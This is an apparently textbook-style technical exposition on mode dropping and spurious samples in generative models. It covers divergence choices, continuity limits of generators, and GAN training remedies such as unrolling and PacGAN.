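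The choice of divergence matters most when the model is too simple for the data. Take two equal modes at $-4$ and $4$, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a model that consists of a single Gaussian. As Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019) explain in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, the forward KL is lowest when the model has the mean and variance of the data, here 0 and 17. This broad Gaussian puts 37% of its samples between $-2$ and 2, where only 2% of the data lie. The alternative is a narrow Gaussian that fits one mode and ignores the other:

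| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broad Gaussian across both modes | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Narrow Gaussian on one mode | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the broad Gaussian, with its spurious samples in the middle, and reverse KL favours the narrow one.

### Objectives between the two KLs

Both KLs belong to a family of measures known as f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f = \int p_\theta(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right)dx,$$

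where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The ratio inside $f$ is 0 in a spurious mode and infinite in a dropped one, so the behaviour of $f$ at these two extremes largely determines the cost of each error. For models A and B,

$$D_f(A) = (1-s)\,f\!\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right) + s\,f(0), \qquad D_f(B) = f(r) + (1-r)\lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{f(u)}{u}.$$

Forward KL has $f(u) = u\log u$, so $f(0) = 0$ and $f(u)/u$ tends to infinity as $u \to \infty$. Reverse KL has $f(u) = -\log u$, so $f(0)$ is infinite and $f(u)/u$ tends to 0 as $u \to \infty$.

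The α-divergence has a dial that runs from one KL to the other. Zhao, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Adversarial Learning via α-Divergence*, define it as

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left[1 - \int p_\theta(x)^\alpha\, p_{\text{data}}(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx\right].$$

The divergence approaches forward KL as $\alpha \to 0$ and reverse KL as $\alpha \to 1$. The integral is $(1-s)^\alpha$ for model A and $r^{1-\alpha}$ for model B, so the divergence is finite for both errors when $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

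The original GAN game has its own place in this family. With a perfect discriminator, the minimax loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m).$$

This divergence is symmetric. Spending 20% of the samples on spurious modes costs exactly as much as dropping modes with 20% of the data.

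Most GANs use the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, which is closer to reverse KL. To see why, split the loss into two parts:

$$-\log D = -\log\frac{D}{1-D} - \log(1-D).$$

For a perfect discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so the first part, averaged over generated samples, gives the gradient of the reverse KL. The second part is the minimax loss with its sign reversed. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the generator therefore follows the gradient of

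$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_g, p_{\text{data}}).$$

Writing out the definitions shows that the whole expression equals $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, which is zero only when the two distributions match, so the minus sign does not mean that the loss partly pushes the generator away from the data. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the "softened reverse KL" that *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) identifies as the loss's approximate objective. Spurious modes still carry an infinite penalty, and dropped modes are penalized even less than under ordinary reverse KL.

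The formulas give these costs:

| Objective | 20% of samples spurious | Half the data dropped | A 1% mode dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forward KL | 0.22 | ∞ | ∞ |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | 0.25 | 5.16 | 0.10 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 0.020 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.9 | 2.02 | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| Reverse KL | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.0035 |
| Non-saturating GAN loss | ∞ | 0.26 | 0.0031 |

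The objectives have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The infinite penalty for dropping a mode disappears as soon as $\alpha$ rises above 0. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, which is close to forward KL, the penalty for losing a 1% mode is less than half the penalty for making 20% of the samples spurious. An intermediate divergence therefore discourages dropping large modes much more than dropping rare ones.

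There are other ways to move between the two KLs. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, changes the ratio of real to generated samples that a GAN's discriminator receives. For energy-based models, Yu, Song and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence*, use a family of objectives with a parameter $\gamma$ that recovers forward KL as $\gamma \to 0$. If the data have the same density in every mode, the penalty for dropping half the modes is $\log 2/(\gamma(1+\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is 0.35, so training an energy-based model this way removes forward KL's unlimited penalty for dropping modes.

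### Reverse KL in recent distillation work

Reverse KL still causes problems in new systems, particularly in distillation, which trains a fast student model to imitate a slower teacher. One popular method, Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD), minimises the reverse KL from the student to its teacher, a diffusion model. The student then needs perhaps 4 steps to make a video, instead of the teacher's 50. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CoDMD* that such students tend to produce weak motion, broken layouts and clips that resemble one another.

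They also work out what happens to a student that can cover only one of the teacher's separate modes. If the student has distribution $Q$ and covers a mode with distribution $P_j$ and weight $\pi_j$, its reverse KL to the whole teacher is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_j) - \log \pi_j.$$

The first term measures the fit within the mode, and the second favours heavier modes. A mode with 50% of the probability has an advantage of $\log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ over one with 30%, so the student should choose the lighter mode only if it can fit that mode better by more than 0.51. The formula does not depend on what the other modes contain.

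*Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains why a student has difficulty recovering a lost mode. Reverse KL is an average over the student's own samples, so a missing mode contributes no samples and no gradient. *DistillAlign* (2026) describes several attempts to counter this, including video methods that add a forward-KL term to preserve variety in motion.

*CoDMD* keeps the reverse KL and adds a term that compares the similarities between pairs of samples and between pairs of frames. For its smaller model, this raised the total score on the video benchmark VBench from 83.38 to 84.46, with a particularly large gain in the amount of motion. Adding another training signal can therefore help, but the result does not isolate the effect of reverse KL, and VBench does not count modes.

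### The case against blaming the divergence

Goodfellow once believed that GANs produced sharp images because of the divergence they minimised. He later gave two reasons to doubt this, and both also apply to mode dropping.

One is that GANs trained with forward KL still produce sharp images from only a few modes. A GAN can approximate maximum likelihood if its generator uses the loss

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\exp\!\left(\sigma^{-1}(D(G(z)))\right)\right],$$

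where $\sigma^{-1}$ recovers the discriminator's raw score. If forward KL were enough to keep every mode, these GANs should keep them. Goodfellow's evidence is a set of sample images from GANs trained with different divergences, which is a weak way to count modes, but it does show that the change of divergence had no dramatic effect.

The other reason is that reverse KL doesn't favor keeping fewer modes than the network can represent, yet GANs often do this. In the simple case above, the objective $-\log r$ falls as the model keeps more of the data, so the best model keeps every mode it can represent without adding spurious ones. Reverse KL can therefore explain why a small generator drops some modes, but not why a large one drops modes it could have kept. Goodfellow concluded that a defect in the training procedure causes this additional mode dropping.

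Training can get stuck at Model B even with a perfect discriminator. On the modes the model keeps, $p_{\text{data}}/p_g = r$ everywhere, so the discriminator's output is the constant $r/(1+r)$. If the model has dropped half the data, the discriminator returns ⅓ for every generated sample. Because the output is constant, its gradient is zero, and the generator has no direction in which to move its samples. This is true for every GAN loss that depends only on $D(G(z))$, including the one for forward KL, even though the forward KL of this model is infinite. Real discriminators are imperfect, and whether their errors help or hurt depends on the training dynamics.

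A model with enough capacity has the same best solution under forward and reverse KL. If the model is close to the data, with $p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}(1+\varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon(x)$, both divergences are approximately $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\varepsilon^2]$. For example, a model that gives 11% of its probability to a mode containing 10% of the data has a forward KL of 0.00052 and a reverse KL of 0.00054. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that the gradients agree to first order in this situation, so the choice of KL matters only when the student and teacher differ substantially.

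One experiment tests this with a small model that predicts the next word in many contexts. When there were few contexts, the student could match the teacher, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability, was almost the same whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL. When there were more contexts than it could fit, forward KL gave the student a higher entropy than the teacher. At an optimum, this excess entropy equals the remaining forward KL. Reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy, but raised it when the task became too hard or the teacher's predictions were too diffuse.

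Zhang, Bird and colleagues give direct evidence that reverse KL can keep every mode. They trained a network with reverse KL on seven Gaussians arranged in a circle, and it covered all seven. To achieve this, they had to blur both the data and the model with noise, which made distant modes overlap, and gradually reduce the noise during training. For handwritten digits, they trained with forward KL first to avoid losing modes. The best solution under reverse KL contains all the modes, but gradient descent may not reach it without this kind of help.

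The results that treat a GAN as minimising a particular divergence also assume access to the true data distribution, but training uses a finite set of examples. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, point out that the reverse KL from a continuous model to a finite training set is infinite or undefined, because almost no sample from the model is in the training set. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every such model. A discriminator with limited capacity smooths over the gaps between training examples, so the formulas can still be a useful guide, but they do not describe exactly what a real GAN minimises.

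### Why a continuous generator cannot jump between modes

GAN generators face another limit that does not depend on the loss. The random input $z$ usually comes from a Gaussian, whose possible values form one connected region. A neural network is continuous, so its outputs also form one connected region. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can gradually turn into a picture of a cat while always showing one or the other. If it can't, a generator that produces both animals must also produce some pictures that show neither.

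A simple example has data at only two points, $-2$ and $2$, and inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. A continuous generator that outputs $-2$ for some inputs and $2$ for others must pass through every value between them. A steeper transition covers fewer inputs, but it always takes up some of the input space. The generator can avoid the transition only by outputting the same point every time and dropping the other.

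The size of the problem depends on how steep the generator can be. Suppose its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input; $L$ is known as the Lipschitz constant. If two modes are a distance $D$ apart, the inputs that produce one must be at least $D/L$ away from the inputs that produce the other. Any probability that the Gaussian places in this gap becomes spurious samples. A result in geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, shows that the gap holds the least probability when it is a flat slab. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of samples in the two modes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, it follows that

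$$\Phi^{-1}(a) + \Phi^{-1}(b) \le -\frac{D}{L}.$$

When the modes have equal shares, the spurious share is at least $2\Phi(D/2L) - 1$. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) used the same inequality to prove a slightly weaker version of this bound in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*. For a generator with $L = D$, the general formula gives the following limits:

| Share in the second mode | Largest possible share in the first | Smallest possible spurious share |
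|---:|---:|---:|
| 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 10% | 61% | 29% |
| 1% | 91% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |

At a fixed steepness, the generator can reduce its spurious samples only by moving towards dropping a mode. A steeper generator can produce fewer spurious samples while keeping both modes. With equal modes, the spurious share can fall to 1% if the steepness $L$ is about 40 times the gap $D$ between the modes.

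In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) derived a single bound that covers both errors. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For data divided equally between two separate modes, every generator with Lipschitz constant $L$ is a distance of at least $\Phi(D/2L) - \tfrac12$ from the data, however it divides its samples. When $L = D$, the bound is 0.19.

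The problem grows slowly with the number of modes. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, considered generators that give $m$ modes equal shares and have an input with at least $m-1$ dimensions. For sufficiently steep generators, they found that the spurious share is at least

$$e^{-3/2}\,\frac{D}{L}\sqrt{\log m},$$

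where $D$ is now the smallest distance between two modes. At $D/L = 0.1$, this gives at least 3.4% for 10 modes and 5.9% for 1,000. The bound is loose, so the true minimum may be considerably higher. They also checked whether real GANs keep their modes balanced. On MNIST, each digit received between 9.2% and 10.9% of the samples, and on CIFAR-10 each class received between 8.3% and 11.9%. Those GANs had not dropped any class, so if the classes are truly separate, continuity forces them to produce some samples in between.

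### Testing the continuity argument

Salmona and colleagues tested these ideas by training a GAN, a VAE and a diffusion model on two equal Gaussians centred at $-10$ and $10$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The VAE put many samples between the modes. The GAN put few there but missed parts of the modes. The diffusion model avoided both problems.

A generator would need a Lipschitz constant of at least $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, to reproduce this distribution exactly. The constant is so large because an exact match must also reproduce the tiny probability between the modes. For two modes concentrated at points 20 apart, a constant of about 800 is enough to reduce the spurious share to 1%.

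As expected, the GAN concentrated on one mode when Salmona and colleagues limited the generator's steepness with spectral normalisation, which kept its Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. When they allowed constants of about 5, 15 and 25, it produced both modes, but training became less stable and the generator more prone to collapse. A technique that makes a GAN easier to train can therefore also make it drop modes.

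Diffusion models largely avoid the limit because they apply a network many times. Each application can be fairly smooth while the whole sequence separates nearby inputs sharply. But separating modes does not ensure that each one has the right weight. In an experiment with noisy copies of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, the diffusion model produced the two digits in the wrong proportions.

Another way to avoid the tradeoff is to break up the connected input. Khayatkhoei and colleagues use several generators, each of which can cover a different mode, and choose one at random for each sample. Their method must also learn the probability of choosing each generator. If there are more generators than modes and all are equally likely, several generators must divide one mode between them, and training them to stay distinct can leave parts of it uncovered. Tanielian and colleagues keep a single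 generator but reject inputs where its output changes most rapidly, since these are likely to produce samples in the gap between modes. This reduces spurious samples without making the generator drop a mode.

Continuity is much less of a problem for an energy function. Suppose an energy can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance and has the same value at the centres of two modes a distance $D$ apart. Halfway between them, the energy can be higher by as much as $KD/2$, which makes the density there $e^{-KD/2}$ times the density at the centres. A slope of only $K = 20/D$ allows a ratio of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A smooth energy function can therefore separate modes well, although this slows mixing. Spurious modes in energy-based models need a different explanation, such as failures of the negative phase.

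The argument also depends on the data forming separate modes, which is plausible for digits but harder to establish for photographs. Salmona and colleagues suggest that GANs may work well on celebrity faces because faces do not form well-separated groups. If a continuous series of realistic faces connects any two photographs, the generator can follow it without producing spurious images.

### The digits-and-symbols experiment

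The arguments so far concern particular objectives and generators. In *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) asked more generally whether a model can learn to represent every handwritten digit without also learning to represent other kinds of symbol.

Kégl and colleagues trained 187 autoencoders on MNIST's 60,000 training images. An autoencoder compresses an image into an internal code and then tries to reconstruct the image from that code. The models differed in depth, code size and sparsity, and some learned to remove noise from corrupted images. The researchers considered a model able to represent an image if the absolute pixel differences between the image and its reconstruction added up to less than 50. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so this allows an average error of about 0.06 per pixel.

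They then measured two rates:

$$\text{in-class rate} = \frac{\text{test digits reconstructed}}{\text{all test digits}}, \qquad \text{out-of-class rate} = \frac{\text{symbols reconstructed}}{\text{all test symbols}}.$$

The symbols were 91,853 handwritten mathematical symbols from 343 classes, none of which the autoencoders had seen in training. A low in-class rate indicates missing modes, and a high out-of-class rate indicates spurious ones. No model did well on both:

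| Model | Digits reconstructed | Symbols reconstructed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First to reconstruct 99.5% of digits | 99.5% | about 30% |
| First to reject 95% of symbols | about 60% | 5% |
| Largest difference between the two rates | 95% | about 10% |

Some mathematical symbols look like digits, so Kégl and colleagues checked whether this explained the result. They trained a classifier to tell digits from symbols, and it misclassified only 0.2% of test images. It classified most of the reconstructed symbols as symbols, so the autoencoders were not simply turning them into digits. The autoencoders could also generate images by starting from random pixels and repeatedly reconstructing the result. Those that rejected most symbols generated digits with little variety, while those that accepted most symbols generated mainly non-digits.

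This is good evidence of a trade-off for these autoencoders, but it does not prove that every generative model faces one. The experiment tests whether a model can represent an image, not how often the model would generate it. A model that copied any input perfectly would reconstruct all the symbols, yet sampling from it might almost never produce one. The experiment excluded GANs because there is no simple way to test whether a GAN can reconstruct a given image.

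The training objective may also be responsible. It rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing digits but does not penalize it for reconstructing anything else. The negative phase of training an energy-based model adds such a penalty, at least for the spurious samples its Markov chains find.

The classifier is evidence that both errors can be low at once. It could filter the outputs of an autoencoder that reconstructs 99.5% of digits, removing nearly all the symbols and very few digits. This approach requires examples of the unwanted symbols, which are not normally available, and it might not work for symbols unlike those in the training set. But it shows that a neural network can separate digits from these symbols. Kégl and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models they studied and call for tests on other model families.

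### Moving along a curve or shifting it

The autoencoders also show how progress is possible despite the trade-off. The model that reconstructed 99.5% of digits and 30% of symbols was not clearly better or worse than the one that reconstructed 60% of digits and 5% of symbols. A model that reconstructed 99.5% of digits and only 5% of symbols would be better than both.

Li and Malik draw the same distinction with a curve of precision against recall. A model can move along its curve by dropping difficult modes, which makes its samples look better but lowers recall. A better model shifts the whole curve, so that precision rises at the same recall, but one cannot tell these two changes apart from sample quality alone.

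In *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018), Li and Malik argue that maximum likelihood avoids this ambiguity because it guarantees full recall. A model with zero density at even one training example has a likelihood of zero, so any gain in precision must come from a better model. Their method trains a generator on the same principle. For each training example, it finds the nearest generated sample and moves that sample closer. Every example has a nearest sample, so the method cannot ignore an example as a GAN can.

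However, full recall here means only that the density is above zero at every example. A model has full recall even if it produces a mode containing 1% of the data only once in a million samples, although someone looking at its output would be unlikely to find that mode. A model trained by maximum likelihood therefore also needs a test of whether its modes appear in the right proportions.

To compare two models fairly, one can adjust them to the same recall and then compare their precision. The rejection method of Tanielian and colleagues is one way to adjust a GAN. Rejecting more inputs removes more samples between the modes, but rejecting too many also removes realistic samples. Plotting precision against recall at several rejection rates gives a curve for each GAN. A GAN whose curve is higher throughout has better precision at every level of recall. If the curves cross, the choice depends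 on which error matters more for the intended use.

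## Training a GAN that keeps its modes

The choice of divergence and the continuity of the generator explain some dropped modes, but GANs also drop modes that their networks could represent. Researchers have traced this to four problems in training: generator updates that treat the discriminator as fixed, bad local minima in the loss, discriminators that are too small, and updates that are too noisy.

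### Cycling between modes

The solution of $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$ is the generator with the lowest loss after the discriminator has responded to it. Reversing the order to $\max_D \min_G V(D,G)$ gives a different problem, in which the generator responds to a fixed discriminator. The generator's loss is then a simple average over its samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

and it is lowest when every sample lies at the single point where $D$ is highest. Ordinary training computes each generator update against the current discriminator, so it can behave like either problem. Metz and colleagues describe each of these updates as a partial collapse towards that single point.

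Suppose the data fall equally into two modes, A and B, and the generator currently produces A 60% of the time. If each network moves all the way to its best response, training goes as follows:

1. The discriminator outputs $0.5/(0.5+0.6) = 0.45$ at A and $0.5/(0.5+0.4) = 0.56$ at B.
2. B has the higher score, so the generator moves all its samples to B.
3. The discriminator's output falls to $0.5/(0.5+1) = 0.33$ at B and rises to 1 at A.
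4. The generator moves all its samples to A, the two scores swap, and the cycle continues.

Each move greatly improves $V$ for the generator until the discriminator responds. $V$ is then $-0.95$, which is worse for the generator than the $-1.39$ of an even split. But the even split is not stable here either. The discriminator outputs ½ at both modes, so the generator's loss is the same for every split, and nothing pulls the generator back if it drifts.

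Real updates are much smaller, but the same cycling can occur. Metz and colleagues trained a standard GAN on eight Gaussians arranged in a circle. The generator moved around the circle and never gave substantial probability to more than one Gaussian at a time. The final samples alone would show seven dropped modes but not the cycling. One can detect the cycling by saving samples throughout training and checking whether different modes appear at different times.

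### A single decision boundary

A GAN can also get stuck with modes missing. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) shows how this happens with a finite number of samples. The original convergence proof works because the loss is convex in the density $p_g$, but it is not convex in the positions of individual samples.

The simplest case has two data points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two generated samples. Against the best possible discriminator, the loss, which is $V/2$, has only four values:

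| Position of the generated samples | $D(x_1)$ | $D(x_2)$ | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither on a data point | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One on $x_1$, the other elsewhere | ½ | 1 | −0.35 |
| Both on $x_1$ | ⅓ | 1 | −0.48 |
| One on each data point | ½ | ½ | −0.69 |

If both samples are on $x_1$, one of them has to move to $x_2$ to reach the best solution. The loss rises from $-0.48$ to $-0.35$ as soon as that sample leaves $x_1$ and falls again only when it reaches $x_2$, so the collapsed state is a local minimum. Sun and colleagues proved that with $n$ data points there are $n^n - n!$ of these bad minima, one for every way of placing all the generated samples on data points with at least one repeat. For $n = 10$ this is almost 10 billion, compared with 3.6 million arrangements that cover every point.

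One explanation for mode dropping is that a single decision boundary separates real and generated samples. The generator can lower its loss by moving its samples just across the boundary, near the closest real data point. The discriminator then shifts the boundary, and the generator moves its samples across it again. The samples can stay around the same data point indefinitely, because nothing directs them to other data points.

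The remedy they analyse is a pairing loss, which compares each generated sample with a real one. If $a$ is the discriminator's raw score and $y_i$ is the generated sample paired with $x_i$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(a(x_i) - a(y_i)\big).$$

The discriminator raises this value and the generator lowers it. When both generated samples are on $x_1$, the loss is $-0.35$. The sample paired with $x_2$ can now leave $x_1$ without raising the loss, and the loss falls to $-0.69$ when the sample reaches $x_2$. Sun and colleagues proved that every arrangement of generated samples has a path like this to full coverage, although gradient descent may not find it.

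The proofs assume a discriminator that can be any continuous function, so it can single out a stray sample immediately. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Sun and colleagues trained small GANs on two clusters of points, around 0 and 4. With the classic loss, the discriminator's loss hovered near 0.48 while the generator was stuck on one cluster. At iteration 2,800 the discriminator's output was about ⅓ at 0 and 1 at 4, as the theory predicts. The generator eventually escaped, but with the pairing loss it took only 800 iterations, about a third as many as with the classic loss. Wider networks also escaped faster.

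A discriminator loss that plateaus below its ideal value can therefore be a warning sign. In the many implementations that add the real and generated terms instead of averaging them, the ideal value is 1.39, and dropping one of two equal modes gives a plateau at 0.95. But this sign is useful only for large modes. Losing a mode with 1% of the data lowers the plateau from 1.386 to 1.379, which would be hard to notice in a fluctuating loss.

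The advantage of the pairing loss on photographs depends on the rest of the set-up. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the FID from 49.1 to 33.8 in a plain convolutional network, but only from 28.1 to 27.2 with spectral normalisation of the discriminator. A more direct test for dropped modes used MNIST digits in deliberately unequal proportions. The classic loss led to collapse, while the pairing loss generated digits in proportions similar to the data's.

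### What a limited discriminator can miss

A generator gets no signal to add variety if the discriminator cannot detect that any is missing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a limit on what a discriminator with $p$ parameters can detect. Draw $m$ images at random from the data distribution, and consider a generator that produces only those images. If

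$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, the objective of the best discriminator of this size is within $\epsilon$ of its value for a perfect generator. Here $c$ is a constant, and $\phi$ is the function that converts the discriminator's output into a loss, such as a logarithm modified to stay finite. $\Delta$ limits the size of $\phi$, $L_\phi$ limits its steepness, and $L$ limits how quickly the discriminator changes with its parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, $m$ is about $p/\epsilon^2$.

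The proof uses the fact that there are only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators with $p$ parameters. For any one of them, the average output over $m$ random images is close to the average over the whole data distribution when $m is large, and a large enough $m$ makes this true for all of them at once. More training images do not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity.

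With a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images. This is far more than most training sets contain, so the theorem alone does not explain why the birthday test found at most about 160,000 distinct faces from DCGAN. The theorem proves that a generator with limited variety could fool the discriminator, but it does not prove that training would produce such a generator.

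The theorem is also more about the number of distinct images than about dropped modes. A random sample of 100 million images would include about a million from a mode with 1% of the data, so the generator in the proof keeps every sizeable mode. Rare modes are hard to protect for the simpler reason that dropping one barely changes the averages a discriminator compares. If a generator drops a mode with a share $\delta$ of the data but keeps the others in proportion, the average of any function between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\delta$. Even a discriminator that could use any such function would get a signal of only 0.01 from a missing 1% mode.

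Experiments support the more general idea that a larger discriminator helps. Arora and Zhang found more distinct faces as they enlarged the discriminator, until the number plateaued. On StackedMNIST, Metz and colleagues' standard GAN produced an average of 31 modes when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half the generator's size. When the discriminator is too small, its outputs can settle near ½, as they would after successful training, even though a birthday test still reveals duplicates.

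Arora and colleagues also trained five generators and five discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, this raised the Inception Score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times as many parameters reached 7.34. The score rewards recognisable images from a range of classes. But in the later birthday test, a mixture of three DCGANs produced no more distinct faces than a single DCGAN, so the higher score may not mean more variety.

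### Small batches and random inputs

GAN training estimates gradients from small random batches, which often contain no examples of a rare mode. If a mode makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 50 images has about a 60% chance of missing it, while a batch of 3,200 contains 32 examples of it on average.

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, tested what happens when almost all this randomness disappears. They trained GANs on 12,800 images, using a fixed set of 12,800 noise inputs instead of drawing new ones at every step. The largest batches had 3,200 images and gave results similar to using the whole set at once. They kept the usual non-saturating loss and Gaussian noise. To look for dropped images, they measured the pixel difference between each of 200 training images and its nearest generated image, with pixel values from 0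 to 255:

| Batch size | Extra noise in inputs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,200 | No | 1.6 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 800 | No | 3.3 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| 200 | No | 7.8 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| 50 | No | 9.4 | 29.5 | 32.6 |
| 3,200 | Yes | 7.2 | 32.2 | 33.9 |

With the largest batches and no extra noise, the GAN reproduced the training images almost exactly and dropped very few. Even the worst-matched 5% of CIFAR-10 images differed from their matches by only 7.4 on average, compared with 50.9 for batches of 50. The usual loss and Gaussian noise therefore do not force a GAN to drop training images.

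Yazici and colleagues suggest that noise matters most late in training. At first, the difference between real and generated images is much larger than the random variation between batches. As the generator improves, the difference becomes smaller than this variation, and the discriminator starts to learn superficial features of particular batches.

However, the GAN that dropped almost nothing had memorised its training set, which is rarely the aim. With fixed inputs, training also doesn't constrain the outputs between them, so the continuity argument hardly applies. In pixel distance, a generator that produced new and varied ships could be as far from each training ship as one that produced no ships. The larger distances with small batches may therefore reflect generalisation as well as dropped modes, and Yazici and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Anyone who increases the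 batch size should also check that the generator is not copying the training images.

### Unrolling the discriminator

Unrolling addresses the cycling problem by including the discriminator's response in the generator's loss. Starting from the current discriminator parameters $\theta_D$, the method simulates $K$ discriminator updates to obtain $\theta_D^K$. The gradient for the generator parameters $\theta_G$ is then

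$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G},$$

where $f$ is the GAN objective. After the generator update, the method discards the simulated steps and updates the real discriminator once.

Training the discriminator for $K$ steps before each generator update would provide only the first term. The second term accounts for how the discriminator would change if the generator changed. In the example with modes A and B, this term reduces the apparent benefit of moving every sample to B, because the discriminator's score at B would then fall.

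With ten simulated steps, the GAN that had cycled around eight Gaussians spread out to cover all of them. On StackedMNIST with a quarter-size discriminator, Metz and colleagues found 31 modes without unrolling, 65 with one step, 236 with five and 327 with ten. With a half-size discriminator, one step gave slightly fewer modes than none (524 against 628), but ten gave 817. But every generator update requires $K$ extra discriminator steps and a backward pass through all of them.

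### Showing the discriminator several samples

A discriminator that judges one image at a time has no direct evidence that the images are too similar, and it cannot easily correct a collapsed generator. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) explains that the discriminator may learn to reject the repeated image, but gradient descent cannot separate identical outputs. They all receive the same gradient with respect to the image, so they tend to move together.

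*PacGAN* gives the discriminator $m$ images at once, either all real or all generated, and trains it to return one label for the whole group. It stacks colour images as extra channels in the input layer and leaves the rest of the discriminator unchanged.

Grouping makes dropped modes easier to detect than other errors of the same size. Suppose the data have ten equal modes. One generator drops two of them and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, five at 6% each and five at 14% each. For single images, both are at a total variation distance of 0.20 from the data. For pairs, the distance is

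$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

for the generator that drops modes, because 36% of real pairs include at least one of the missing modes. For the uneven generator it is only 0.24. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that this kind of grouping favours generators with less mode dropping.

On StackedMNIST, a standard DCGAN found 79 of the 1,000 modes on average, with a KL of 4.50. When the discriminator received two images at a time, the GAN found all 1,000 modes in each of ten runs, with a KL of 0.06. The larger input layer does not explain the improvement. A discriminator that took four images had only 0.3% more parameters, and in a separate test with 25 Gaussians, changing the number of parameters tenfold had little effect.

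Results on the birthday test for faces also improved. With the smallest discriminator, the share of batches containing duplicates fell from 100% to 33%. With discriminators 4 and 16 times as large, none of the 20 batches had duplicates.

Minibatch discrimination is an older method that keeps a separate label for each image but gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. A layer in the discriminator measures how close each image's features are to those of the other images, and passes this on along with the features. If generated images are closer together than real ones, the discriminator can use the difference to detect them. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a simpler version used in Progressive GAN. This version computes the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the batch and averages the results, which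 requires no new parameters.

Lin and colleagues compared these methods on StackedMNIST with the small discriminators that Metz and colleagues had used. The results for unrolling and one of the standard GANs come from Metz and colleagues:

| Method | Modes, quarter-size discriminator | KL | Modes, half-size discriminator | KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard GAN, Metz and colleagues | 31 | 5.99 | 628 | 2.58 |
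| Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 4.66 | 817 | 1.43 |
| Standard GAN, Lin and colleagues | 79 | 5.21 | 488 | 2.24 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 3.32 | 837 | 0.84 |
| Two images at once | 485 | 2.61 | 841 | 1.00 |
| Four images at once | 667 | 1.81 | 820 | 1.15 |

Lin and colleagues trained five times as long as Metz and colleagues, so each method is best compared with the standard GAN that the same researchers trained. Grouping made the largest difference with the quarter-size discriminator. With the half-size one, minibatch discrimination did about as well as grouping.

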